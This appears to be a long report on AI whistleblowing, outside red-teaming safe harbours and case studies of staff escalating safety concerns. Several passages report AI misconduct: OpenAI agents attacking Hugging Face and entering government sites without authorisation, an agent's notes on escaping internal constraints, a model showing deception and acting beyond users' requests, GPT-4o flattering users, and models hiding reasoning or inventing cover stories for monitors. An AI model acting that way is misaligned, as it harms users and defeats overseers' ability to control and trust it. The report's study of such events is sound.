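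A safe harbour is a promise not to punish researchers who follow stated rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) asked the main developers for a legal safe harbour, which protects against lawsuits, and a technical one, which protects against account suspensions. Academics need both protections. Longpre and Appel point out that terms of service may forbid "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection, which, read broadly, could cover much ordinary research. The Federation of American Scientists notes that a platform's owner can restrict the accounts researchers depend on.

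Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) found no major developer that offered outside researchers comprehensive protection. In January 2026, HackerOne published standard terms that any of its customers can adopt. A company that adopts them agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, not to take legal action over it, and to support the researcher if someone else sues. It also grants "limited exemptions" from its terms of service, which may or may not prevent account suspension. The terms cover only AI systems that the company owns or controls.

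Adopting HackerOne's AI safe harbour is voluntary. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had generally kept tighter control of outside research. In May 2026, the listing for the old disclosure programme of Anthropic, a HackerOne customer, showed that the company had adopted HackerOne's safe harbour for ordinary software, but the entry for the AI version was blank. The bounty that replaced that programme may have different terms.

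In its disclosure policy, Anthropic promises not to sue people who act in good faith "in our sole determination". A company needs some discretion, since a thief could also claim to be doing research. But a researcher whose findings embarrassed the company might not want it to be the only judge of whether she acted in good faith.

The U.S. Department of Justice said in 2022 that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but this doesn't stop companies from suing researchers. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research. For example, testing whether a chatbot encourages self-harm is not obviously security research.

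### Allegations from campaign groups

Campaign groups mostly compare what a company promised with what it later published. In February 2026, the watchdog group The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI disputed (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Altman had said the model was the first to reach the "high" cybersecurity risk level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The framework calls for special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

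OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous but was meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work independently over long periods. It said its tests and internal experts had found that the new model lacked this ability, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for independent work, and that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release.

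The Midas Project had the better argument on timing, because a company that explains a safety rule only when it releases the model in question invites suspicion that it chose the interpretation to suit that model. It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke the law, and no court or regulator appears to have ruled publicly on the allegation. The group could make its case only because OpenAI had published both the framework and the model's safety report. It could not have discovered a skipped test that the company never mentioned.

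Letters from public officials carry more weight. In August 2026 a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) quotes reports of earlier warning signs, including disconnected monitoring systems and notes in which an agent explained how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints. Some of this came from people familiar with OpenAI's practices, so the officials relied partly on insiders' disclosures. They told OpenAI it may have violated state and federal law. California sued the company over the same incident in November.

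A campaign group has no such powers, and a company may demand documents from it. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had served subpoenas on The Midas Project and on Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53. Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, said OpenAI wanted all of its communications with journalists and others. Jason Kwon of OpenAI said that Encode had sided with Elon Musk in his lawsuit against the company, and that the subpoenas were meant to uncover conflicts of interest or links to competitors. That is a legitimate request in litigation, but even a group with nothing to hide may need to pay a lawyer to respond. California law lets people seek early dismissal of a lawsuit over their statements on public issues, but this is little help against a subpoena from someone else's case.

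### Which whistleblower laws cover outsiders

Most whistleblower laws forbid employers from punishing their own workers. If the evaluator works for an outside organisation in California, section 1102.5 gives her some protection, because a state appeal court held in 2013 that it can cover reports about lawbreaking by third parties. Her organisation could not lawfully dismiss her for telling the Attorney General that the developer had skipped a required test. The developer could still end the partnership, and SB 53's protections for safety staff would not cover her because she doesn't work there.

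The pending AI Whistleblower Protection Act has a similar gap. Gitau and colleagues point out that someone employed by an evaluation organisation is neither an employee nor a contractor of the developer. They want Congress to extend the Act to anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, and cite a federal law that already protects employees of government contractors. Their wording would cover many invited testers but not an academic who used the public product.

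The European Union's directive covers more outsiders, including people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers. It also treats early cancellation of a contract for goods or services as a possible form of retaliation. But a whistleblower must have learned of the breach through work, so an ordinary customer would probably not qualify.

The Securities and Exchange Commission accepts tips from anyone, and its whistleblower programme has rewarded outsiders for years. Sayidali and colleagues contrast this programme with the pending AI bills. An outside tester who knew that a developer had misled investors about its testing could report a possible fraud. She could receive a share of the penalties if they exceeded $1 million, but a complaint only that the model was dangerous would not qualify.

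Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation applies to employers, so being eligible for a reward doesn't guarantee protection. But the SEC's rule against silencing people covers everyone. The $18 million penalty in 2024 was for agreements that J.P. Morgan's brokerage business had made with its customers. A non-disclosure agreement that someone signs to join a test programme therefore can't lawfully stop them from reporting a securities violation to the SEC. The federal trade-secret immunity isn't limited to employees either. Neither rule would make a company restore a researcher's account if it closed it.

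## Cases in which escalation led to change

Employees at large technology companies have sometimes persuaded their leaders to drop a contract, a product or a customer. The best-documented cases come from Google and Microsoft, and most involve decisions that were probably lawful but that staff thought were wrong. Whistleblower law gave those employees little protection, so they relied on petitions, resignations and the press. The evaluator's request more closely resembles OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve a model that had done badly in safety tests.

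| Case | Who received the concern | What changed | Time taken | Did the change last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven | Chief executive | Google let a military contract lapse and pledged not to build AI for weapons | About three months from the first press report | Google removed the pledge in 2025 |
| Google, Dragonfly | Executives, then senators | Google ended work on a censored search engine | Under a year from the first press report | Apparently |
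| Microsoft, Copilot Designer | Microsoft, OpenAI, then Microsoft's board and a regulator | Microsoft blocked some prompts | About three months from the first internal report | The product stayed on sale |
| Microsoft, Israeli surveillance | Executives | Microsoft cut off some services to one military unit | Seven weeks from the main press report | The unit had reportedly moved its data already |
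| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Probably the head of safety systems | OpenAI shelved the model | Not public | OpenAI released a successor in November |

### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 Google agreed to help the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. The technology site Gizmodo revealed the work in March 2018, according to Gray's *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (2018). By early April more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking Google to cancel the project and adopt a policy against ever building "warfare technology". eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project* (2018) noted that dozens of the signers were senior engineers. The Software Ethics Casebook puts the final number of signers at nearly 4,000 and says about a dozen people resigned.

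Google first defended the contract. Diane Greene, who ran its cloud business, tried to reassure staff at a company-wide meeting, and Google described the work as "non-offensive". A spokesman said most people had signed before the company had a chance to explain, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*.

On 1 June Greene told staff that Google would not renew the Maven contract when it ended the following year. A week later Pichai published a set of AI Principles, which included a promise not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. In about three months, the employees had won most of what they asked for. But Google finished the work it had agreed to do and said it would still work with the military in other areas. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir.

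Google kept to its decision on Maven, but its wider pledge on weapons lasted less than seven years. In February 2025 it removed the pledge from its principles, and its leaders argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help governments protect national security. Three senators asked Pichai to explain the change, pointing out that Google had first published the principles after a staff backlash (Office of Senator Jeff Merkley's *Senators Markey, Merkley, Welch Press Google on Changes to AI Commitments* (2025)). Google's leaders could withdraw the pledge at any time because it was a company policy, not a contract with employees.

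Staff tried again in April 2026, when news leaked that Google was about to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai* (Quartz, 2026) reported that about 600 employees from Google DeepMind and the cloud business had signed a letter asking Pichai to block such deals. Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, said publicly that he had spent two months trying to prevent the agreement. Google went ahead with it and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the U.S. military. By early May the letter had about 1,000 signatures, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026).

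Several things had changed since 2018. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, said in the same article that layoffs had weakened tech workers and that Google had closed many of the mailing lists, and the internal social network, that they had used to organise. A DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not know about the contract or the letter because Google had never clearly announced the deal. Refusing had also become much riskier for a company. OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms, and after Anthropic refused them, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk and told defence contractors to stop using its products.

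Objections had more effect at OpenAI than at Google. OpenAI had signed its own Pentagon contract a little earlier. Employees complained, at least one senior person resigned and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Sam Altman apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. It is hard to know how much of this was due to the employees, because customers were also putting pressure on OpenAI, and Google faced no comparable boycott.

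### Google and Dragonfly

Dragonfly was a search engine for China that would have removed content about human rights, democracy, peaceful protest and religion. A group at Google worked on it in secret until the news site The Intercept exposed it in August 2018.

Jack Poulson, a research scientist who had been at Google for more than two years, began asking executives how far the company would go in meeting Chinese demands. He said that after three weeks of escalation almost everyone had answered, "I don't know either" (Oman Observer's *Google’s China plan spurs inquiry from US lawmakers, staff departures*). They may have been honest, since Google might not have decided, but Poulson had reached people senior enough to be responsible for the project and found no one who could tell him its limits.

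Poulson resigned at the end of August. He told The Intercept (2018) that he would have no chance of changing the decision if he waited for the launch, but that leaving beforehand gave him "some chance of impact". He was surprised that so few colleagues did the same. Gizmodo Australia reported that nearly 1,400 of them had signed a letter calling the project unethical before it became public. The letter probably came afterwards, since most of the signers could only have learned of such a closely held project from the press.

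In September Poulson wrote to the Senate's commerce committee, two days before a hearing on data privacy. According to The Intercept (2018), he alleged that some employees might have "actively subverted" an internal privacy review of Dragonfly. At the hearing, Google's chief privacy officer called the project exploratory and said the company was not close to launching a search product in China, according to AIWI's account.

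Google's privacy staff may have done more than anyone to stop the project. According to press reports that December, they complained that the Dragonfly team had hidden from them a system for analysing Chinese search queries. Google shut the system down, which deprived the engineers of data they needed. In July 2019 a Google executive told another Senate committee that the company had terminated Dragonfly, and nothing public suggests Google has revived it.

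AIWI says that Poulson's public advocacy contributed to this outcome. "Contributed" is a fair word, since six senators and at least 14 human rights groups had also written to Google, and Poulson's private questions do not seem to have changed anything before he left. The privacy staff had an advantage he lacked, because Google's procedures required the Dragonfly team to get their review. Similarly, an evaluator whose sign-off the company needs for a launch is in a much stronger position than one who can only object.

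### Microsoft and Copilot Designer

Shane Jones, a software engineering manager at Microsoft, tested the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, in his spare time. He found that it would draw a demon about to eat an infant, and that the prompt "car accident" sometimes produced an image of a sexualised woman beside the wreck. He reported the problem inside Microsoft in December 2023, according to Windows Central.

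When Jones, a Microsoft engineer, raised concerns about the company's Copilot image creator, Microsoft sent him to OpenAI, which had built the underlying model, DALL-E 3. Jones then posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to withdraw the model. By his account, Microsoft's legal department told him to delete the letter, and he did. He later alleged that the department had blocked his attempts to warn the public (Kowatek's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter*). OpenAI said that it had investigated his report immediately and that the technique he described did not bypass its safety systems.

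Jones met Senate staff in February 2024. On 6 March he wrote to Microsoft's board and to the US Federal Trade Commission, which told the Associated Press only that it had received the letter (Fortune, 2024). He said he had repeatedly asked Microsoft to withdraw the product until it was safer, or at least to change its age rating, which was "E for Everyone" on Android phones. ABC 17 News' *Microsoft engineer sounds alarm on AI image-generator to US officials* reported that he wanted the board to commission an independent investigation.

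Microsoft replied that it had internal channels for investigating such concerns and encouraged employees to use them. Jones said he had been using them for three months. Within days of his letters, and after the broadcaster CNBC had produced similar images, Microsoft blocked several of the prompts involved. Other prompts, including "car accident", still gave violent results. Microsoft never took the product off the market, and the board does not appear to have announced an investigation.

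These fixes were useful, but Microsoft had blocked particular words, which did not necessarily make the model less likely to draw disturbing pictures. Companies like this kind of fix because it is quick and stops the model from reproducing the examples in the news.

Jones acted alone, without a petition, and still got further than the thousand Google employees did in 2026. Any journalist could check his claim online in a few minutes, which helped a great deal. The evaluator's claim is about a test result missing from internal records, so a reporter would have to rely on her word or on documents she may not be allowed to share.

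### Microsoft and Israeli military surveillance

No Azure for Apartheid, a staff group named after Microsoft's cloud service, wanted the company to end its contracts with the Israeli military. In October 2024 Microsoft dismissed two employees who had organised a vigil at its headquarters for Palestinians killed in Gaza, saying only that it had ended their employment in line with internal policy. In spring 2025 it dismissed other employees who had interrupted company events.

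Microsoft responded to the substance of the complaints. In May 2025 it announced that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. On 6 August The Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls collected through mass surveillance. Microsoft's standard terms forbid this use. On 15 August Microsoft (2025) announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling.

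Protests continued while the lawyers worked, and at the end of August Microsoft dismissed four employees after demonstrations at its headquarters, citing serious breaches of its policies. Two of them had taken part in a sit-in at the office of the company's president, Brad Smith. An employer is entitled to stop people occupying an executive's office, whatever the merits of their cause, and these employees would have found it hard to argue that Microsoft dismissed them only for what they said.

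On 25 September, seven weeks after The Guardian's report, Microsoft disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services used by the unit. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith told staff that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the newspaper's account, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands. He thanked The Guardian, whose sources outside Microsoft had information the company could not get because it had promised not to look at customers' data. He did not mention the protesters, except perhaps when he said he knew many employees cared about the subject.

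Customer privacy explains only part of why Microsoft took so long. The second review relied on the company's own financial records, documents and messages, many of which Microsoft could presumably have searched in May. But the first review examined whether the technology had been used to harm people, not whether it stored intercepted calls. That scope was narrow enough that an honest investigator could miss the problem, as in Enron's review of Sherron Watkins's memo.

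The withdrawal may not have stopped the surveillance. The unit seems to have moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the article, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead, according to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Lawfare reported that Israeli military officials told local media the unit had backed up the data before losing access. Microsoft kept its cybersecurity work for Israel, and pro-Palestinian groups said it had not done enough (Daily Sabah's *Microsoft curbs some services to Israel over mass Gaza surveillance*).

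In November 2025 Smith also announced a new option in Microsoft's internal reporting portal, called Trusted Technology Review, which lets employees raise concerns about how the company's technology is developed and used. This change could outlast the decision about a single military unit. An engineer who notices a suspicious customer account can now report it there, and such a report might have brought the matter to Smith's attention earlier. Nobody outside Microsoft can yet tell how many employees have used the option or what happened to their reports.

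### OpenAI and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users asked without checking with them.

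OpenAI ran its alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception, and the model scored poorly. Someone with authority over the launch acted on the results without anyone having to organise a petition. The evaluator hopes for the same kind of decision, but her company would first have to run the test.

OpenAI has not said who first raised the problem. The Associated Press attributed the delay to concerns "voiced by" OpenAI's researchers but named none of them (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). An evaluator may have sent the scores to Jain's team as part of her normal work, which would be a good sign for OpenAI's review process. Or someone may have had to argue with executives who wanted to launch, which would make this a case of escalation like the others.

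The company was also under heavy outside pressure. A week earlier it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases getting into government websites without authorisation. State attorneys general had written to it in August about the attack on Hugging Face, and AI executives were due at the White House the day after the announcement. Without this pressure, OpenAI might have been less cautious about the same test scores.

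In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) noted that OpenAI shelved the model even though its annual developer conference opened the next day, and that some users said they would switch to Anthropic. Jackson gave OpenAI credit for the decision but thought it "incredibly worrying" that a private company was making it, since a competitor with the same results might launch anyway. This is a strong argument for outside oversight but a weaker one against internal review, because a regulator would still depend on people inside the company to run the tests and report bad results.

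OpenAI said it would use the same base model for later versions, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. The company reported that the new model scored about the same on most alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, its previous release. The review therefore delayed a new flagship by several weeks and apparently kept a less well-behaved model from the public.

### What the successful cases share

Publicity played a part in all four of the Google and Microsoft cases, and in three of them the press exposed the problem before leaders changed course. Jones reported internally first, but Microsoft blocked the prompts only after his letters and CNBC's tests. In 2024, OpenAI withdrew its exit agreements within a week of a press report. Executives may already have been considering a change in some of these cases, but none made it before the story was public.

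The number of signers seems to matter less than one might expect. Roughly one in 20 people at Google's parent company supported the Maven letter, compared with about one in 200 for the 2026 letter, so lower support may explain part of the difference in outcome. But Google also dropped Dragonfly, even though fewer people signed that letter than the Maven one. Jones acted alone. A petition probably helps most when executives think the signers might leave and would be hard to replace. Executives had more reason to think so in 2018 than after several years of layoffs.

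How much leaders had to give up probably mattered more. Greene reportedly told staff that the Maven contract was worth about $9 million, a trivial sum for Google, although internal emails suggested that executives hoped it would lead to much more. Dragonfly had no users yet. Microsoft blocked a few words in one product and cut off part of one customer's service. By contrast, Google refused in 2026, when it faced losing a much larger government relationship and perhaps a penalty like Anthropic's. OpenAI gave up more than Google or Microsoft had, but only for a few weeks.

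This is mildly encouraging for the evaluator, who is asking for a delay long enough to run one test. It would help to say in her email how long the test takes. A chief executive may agree to a delay of four days, but might imagine losing a quarter's revenue if the email says only that the launch must stop.

These cases are a poor guide to how often a private warning succeeds. If a chief executive reads an evaluator's email, postpones the launch and has someone run the test, the company has no reason to announce it and the evaluator has no reason to call a reporter. The cases that reach the public are mostly those in which a private approach had already failed, or in which outsiders were expecting a product and the company had to explain its absence. AIWI found some company-level change in all six of its cases with named whistleblowers, but because it relied on public information, it had no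 way to find cases in which a chief executive privately agreed to delay a launch.

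## Cases in which leaders were warned and did not act

In four well-documented cases, people at a technology company warned of a danger, the company went ahead, and harm or scandal followed. At Uber, nobody seems to have answered the warning. At OpenAI and Meta, people with authority considered the concern and decided not to act on it, though accounts differ on who decided. An unanswered warning suggests that the reporting system failed. Leaders who consider a warning and reject it may have judged badly or made a reasonable decision that turned out wrong.

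| Case | Warning | Who received it | Reason given for not acting | What followed | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, March 2018 | Test cars crashed too often and some backup drivers lacked training | Seven executives and lawyers | None | A test car killed a pedestrian | Two operators per car, slower tests, a separate safety team |
| Meta, early 2024 | Child-safety staff objected to romantic chatbots | Senior executives, according to court filings | User choice and fewer restrictions | Press exposure and official inquiries | Meta removed the rules and later suspended teenagers' access |
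| OpenAI, GPT-4o, April 2025 | Testers thought the model's behaviour felt off | Those deciding on the launch | Good test scores and user feedback | ChatGPT flattered users and encouraged impulsive acts | Testers' impressions can block a launch |
| OpenAI, Tumbler Ridge, June 2025 | Staff discussed alerting police about a user | Management, by most accounts | No credible and imminent threat | The user killed eight people | Broader criteria for telling police |

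### Uber's self-driving cars

Robbie Miller was a manager in the road-testing group of Uber's self-driving car unit. On 13 March 2018 he sent an 890-word email to the unit's head, Eric Meyhofer, its vice-president of software, Jon Thomason, and five other executives and lawyers. The Information published it that December. Miller wrote that the test cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of the technology or the backup driver, who was supposed to take over in an emergency. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) quotes his claim that a car was damaged nearly every other day in February. He also thought that some drivers had little training and that drivers were rarely fired for repeated infractions.

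As one example of a slow response, Miller wrote that when a car swerved onto a pavement in Pittsburgh, the incident was "essentially ignored" until he raised it with other managers days later. He proposed a smaller fleet, more than one backup driver in each car, and a rule letting junior staff stop the tests if they saw a safety problem, according to The Drive's *Uber Ignored Multiple Warnings Ahead of Fatal Self-Driving Car Crash, Report Says*. He left Uber three days after sending the email. A colleague said that none of the recipients had replied, according to Computing's *Uber manager raised concerns about self-driving vehicle programme*.

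On 18 March, five days after the email, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The only person in the car was streaming a television show on her phone, and she looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash.

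Uber put two people in each car until autumn 2017, when it removed the second person so that it could run more cars. Miller's proposal to bring back the second person was the one most likely to have saved Herzberg, and Uber could have done it almost immediately. It employed 254 operators for 40 cars in Tempe, so it could have put two people in each car by running half as many cars on each shift.

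The recipients might have had some reason to doubt Miller. Uber's records listed 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode over the previous 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. Miller may also have been counting minor damage and manual driving. His claim about discipline had stronger support. Uber's policy called for dismissing anyone who used a phone while operating a car, but it dismissed nine of the 18 operators it had caught and retrained the other nine. Stricter enforcement might still have missed the operator in the Tempe crash, who had a clean disciplinary record and a recent performance award.

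Uber declined to comment on the email when it became public, but told Fortune that an internal safety review had covered the information in it. The company has not explained why nobody replied. Five days was a short time to investigate the whole test programme, but Uber could have acknowledged the email and asked for a second person in each car.

Uber stopped its road tests after the crash and closed the Tempe operation in May. It restarted in December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles an hour and with two operators in each car. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman’s Factual Report*, Uber also created an operational safety team independent of the people developing and testing the cars. Outside consultants had advised the head of the unit to set up more ways for staff to communicate with management. By December, nine months after Herzberg's death,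 Uber had adopted much of what Miller had asked for. An Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging the company, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

The evaluator also has five days, and she too is writing to executives and lawyers. Miller wrote to seven people, and each could have assumed that someone else would answer. The evaluator would do well to ask one recipient, by name, for a decision before the launch.

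### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

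Before the launch, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The model had done well in automated tests, and users in a limited trial seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy, so it had only the testers' impressions to weigh against these good results. OpenAI relied on the results and launched the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

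The trial was a poor check because people tend to enjoy flattery, so the flattery that made a sycophantic model unsafe could also raise its score.

OpenAI said that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. That November, The New York Times reported that staff responsible for the model's behaviour had noticed it validating users excessively and had opened a Slack channel to discuss the problem. If the report is correct, OpenAI had a more specific warning than its account suggests. Either way, it had considered the concern before rejecting it.

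The harm is hard to measure because the update was live for only a few days and other versions of the model could also be sycophantic. OpenAI acknowledged that sycophancy could affect users' mental health or lead them to rely on ChatGPT too much.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the metrics looked good. By September 2026 it was willing to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra over poor alignment test scores, but nobody outside the company can say whether it has since held back a model only because testers disliked talking to it. The evaluator has an easier case to make than the GPT-4o testers did, because her chief executive can check whether a result exists without trusting her instincts.

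### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and an educational assistant at her former school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account about eight months earlier, after its automated system flagged conversations about gun violence. About a dozen employees had discussed alerting Canadian police, according to The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

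OpenAI did not alert them. A spokesperson said her activity had not met the company's threshold of a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

Accounts differ on who at OpenAI decided not to tell the police. Fortune (2026) reported that the employees debated it and decided against it, whereas The Decoder attributed the decision to management. Survivors who sued in September alleged that a safety team had recommended a referral and that company leaders vetoed it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). They also alleged that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was in charge of the decision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision or that the investigators reported to him.

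British Columbia went further in its own suit, alleging that Sam Altman and other leaders had overruled the safety staff. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) notes that the province relied on insiders who had spoken to the Wall Street Journal. If the province is right, leaders rejected a concern that staff had escalated. In Fortune's version, staff made the decision themselves and did not escalate it to leaders.

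Companies have good reasons not to report every violent conversation. Many people write crime fiction or say angry things they don't mean, and a police visit can harm someone who has done nothing wrong. If one in every thousand accounts flagged for violence belonged to a future attacker, a company that reported them all would send the police to 999 other people for each attacker. But OpenAI faced the narrower question of whether to report an account it had already judged serious enough to ban. The ban did not alert the police, and she was able to return to ChatGPT by opening a new account.

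Later that February, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had broadened its criteria for contacting the police, so that a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. It said it would have reported the account under the new rules. In April, Altman apologised to the town in a public letter. British Columbia alleges that he promised reforms and did not follow through, while OpenAI says it remains committed to working with governments and the police.

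Survivors and victims' relatives had filed seven lawsuits by the summer, and witnesses to the shooting filed 30 more in September. The witnesses want all of OpenAI's internal documents about its decision not to tell the police, according to paNOW's *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (2026). TechSpot's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reported that the province sued on 21 September, accusing the company of negligence and of designing an unsafe product.

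OpenAI had by then filed dozens of motions to dismiss the earlier cases (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). In November it argued that conversations with AI deserve the same First Amendment protection as books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). It has also tried to keep the attacker's chat logs sealed and has lost at least one bid to do so (Global News, *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*). If the plaintiffs get the internal documents, they may be able to establish who recommended what and who refused.

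An employee who disagreed with the decision could have called the police without permission, but at serious risk. SB 53 was not yet in force, and even now its protection for reporting dangers covers only catastrophic risks. The employee would also have disclosed a user's private conversations against the company's instructions.

### Meta's chatbots and minors

In August 2025, the press revealed a 200-page internal Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to engage minors in romantic or sensual conversations. According to AIWI, Meta's legal team, engineers and chief ethicist had all approved it. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, said the examples in it were mistaken and inconsistent with its policies, and removed them. Forty-four state attorneys general then wrote to AI companies, and the Senate opened an investigation.

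The legal department's lawyers had approved the rules, so an employee who objected and followed the usual advice to consult that department would have been asking them to reverse their own decision.

Internal messages suggest that Meta's child-safety staff warned in early 2024 against romantic chatbots that played the part of minors. Staff also pressed for controls that would let parents switch the chatbots off. New Mexico's attorney general filed the messages as evidence in a lawsuit against Meta over the safety of children on its platforms, and Reuters reported on them in January 2026. Employees wrote that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wanted explicit conversations blocked for younger teenagers but otherwise favoured fewer restrictions, citing choice and opposition to censorship. They also wrote that he had refused the parental controls.

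Much of this comes second-hand from employees describing what they understood Zuckerberg to have decided. Meta accused the state of selecting documents to give a false picture. On the state's account, Zuckerberg considered the safety staff's warning, accepting some of their advice and overruling the rest. Meta announced parental controls in October 2025 and suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026, about two years after staff had raised the problem.

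### Allowing for hindsight

These cases became public because something went wrong or because a reporter obtained a document. Executives also reject many warnings about harms that never happen, and those rarely make the news. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, told executives that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. Google reviewed and rejected the claim, and most AI researchers agreed with Google. Nathan Labenz, the outside tester who took his worries about GPT-4 to an OpenAI director, later decided that the company took safety more seriously than he had feared.

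It is fairer to judge leaders by what they could have known at the time and what it would have cost to take the warning seriously. A precaution that would prevent a harm is worth taking if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a four-day delay would cost the evaluator's company $5 million, and an unsafe release could do $1 billion of damage. The delay would be worthwhile if the chance of that damage were above 0.5 per cent, so the chief executive could be right to wait even if the evaluator was almost certainly wrong.

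The evaluator is asking for a test that her company's own rule requires. The company accepted the burden of testing when it adopted the rule, and running the test would largely settle whether her worry is justified. She is not asking the company to delay a launch over every one-in-200 worry. A company that did so might never release anything, and its staff would soon learn that any objection could stop a product.

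Uber did worst by this standard. Its executives had a detailed warning from someone whose job was to run the tests, and an easy precaution was available. OpenAI's decision on GPT-4o was a smaller mistake, since the testers' concern was vague and the company could withdraw the update quickly, but a short delay would have done the company little harm. If the filings are accurate, Zuckerberg overruled specialists who knew the subject better than he did, and parental controls would have limited the product without ending it. The Tumbler Ridge decision was the hardest, because much of the harm from a lower threshold would have fallen on innocent users.

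Leaders who reject a warning can record who considered it, what they checked and why they went ahead, which makes the decision easier to judge later. The record also helps directors if shareholders sue.

### Going public instead

Some insiders go public when they think their leaders already know about a danger and accept it. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him and that Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce legislation to pause AI development. Neither company immediately replied to a request for comment. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

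Press coverage of Coxon's resignation mentions no formal internal report. A formal report might have achieved little, because he objected to the AI race, and a compliance team can't investigate a whole industry. Anthropic's leaders had also warned publicly about the speed of AI development, so he would not have been telling them anything new. Unlike any internal channel, his posts reached people who could put pressure on both companies at once.

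Two months later, Axios reported similar fears among a larger group. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the companies. They said many employees no longer believed that the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some wanted the companies to keep such models for internal use, and others wanted the companies to stop training new ones. The sources described models that hid their reasoning or invented cover stories to satisfy the people monitoring them. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared that executives would put profit first.

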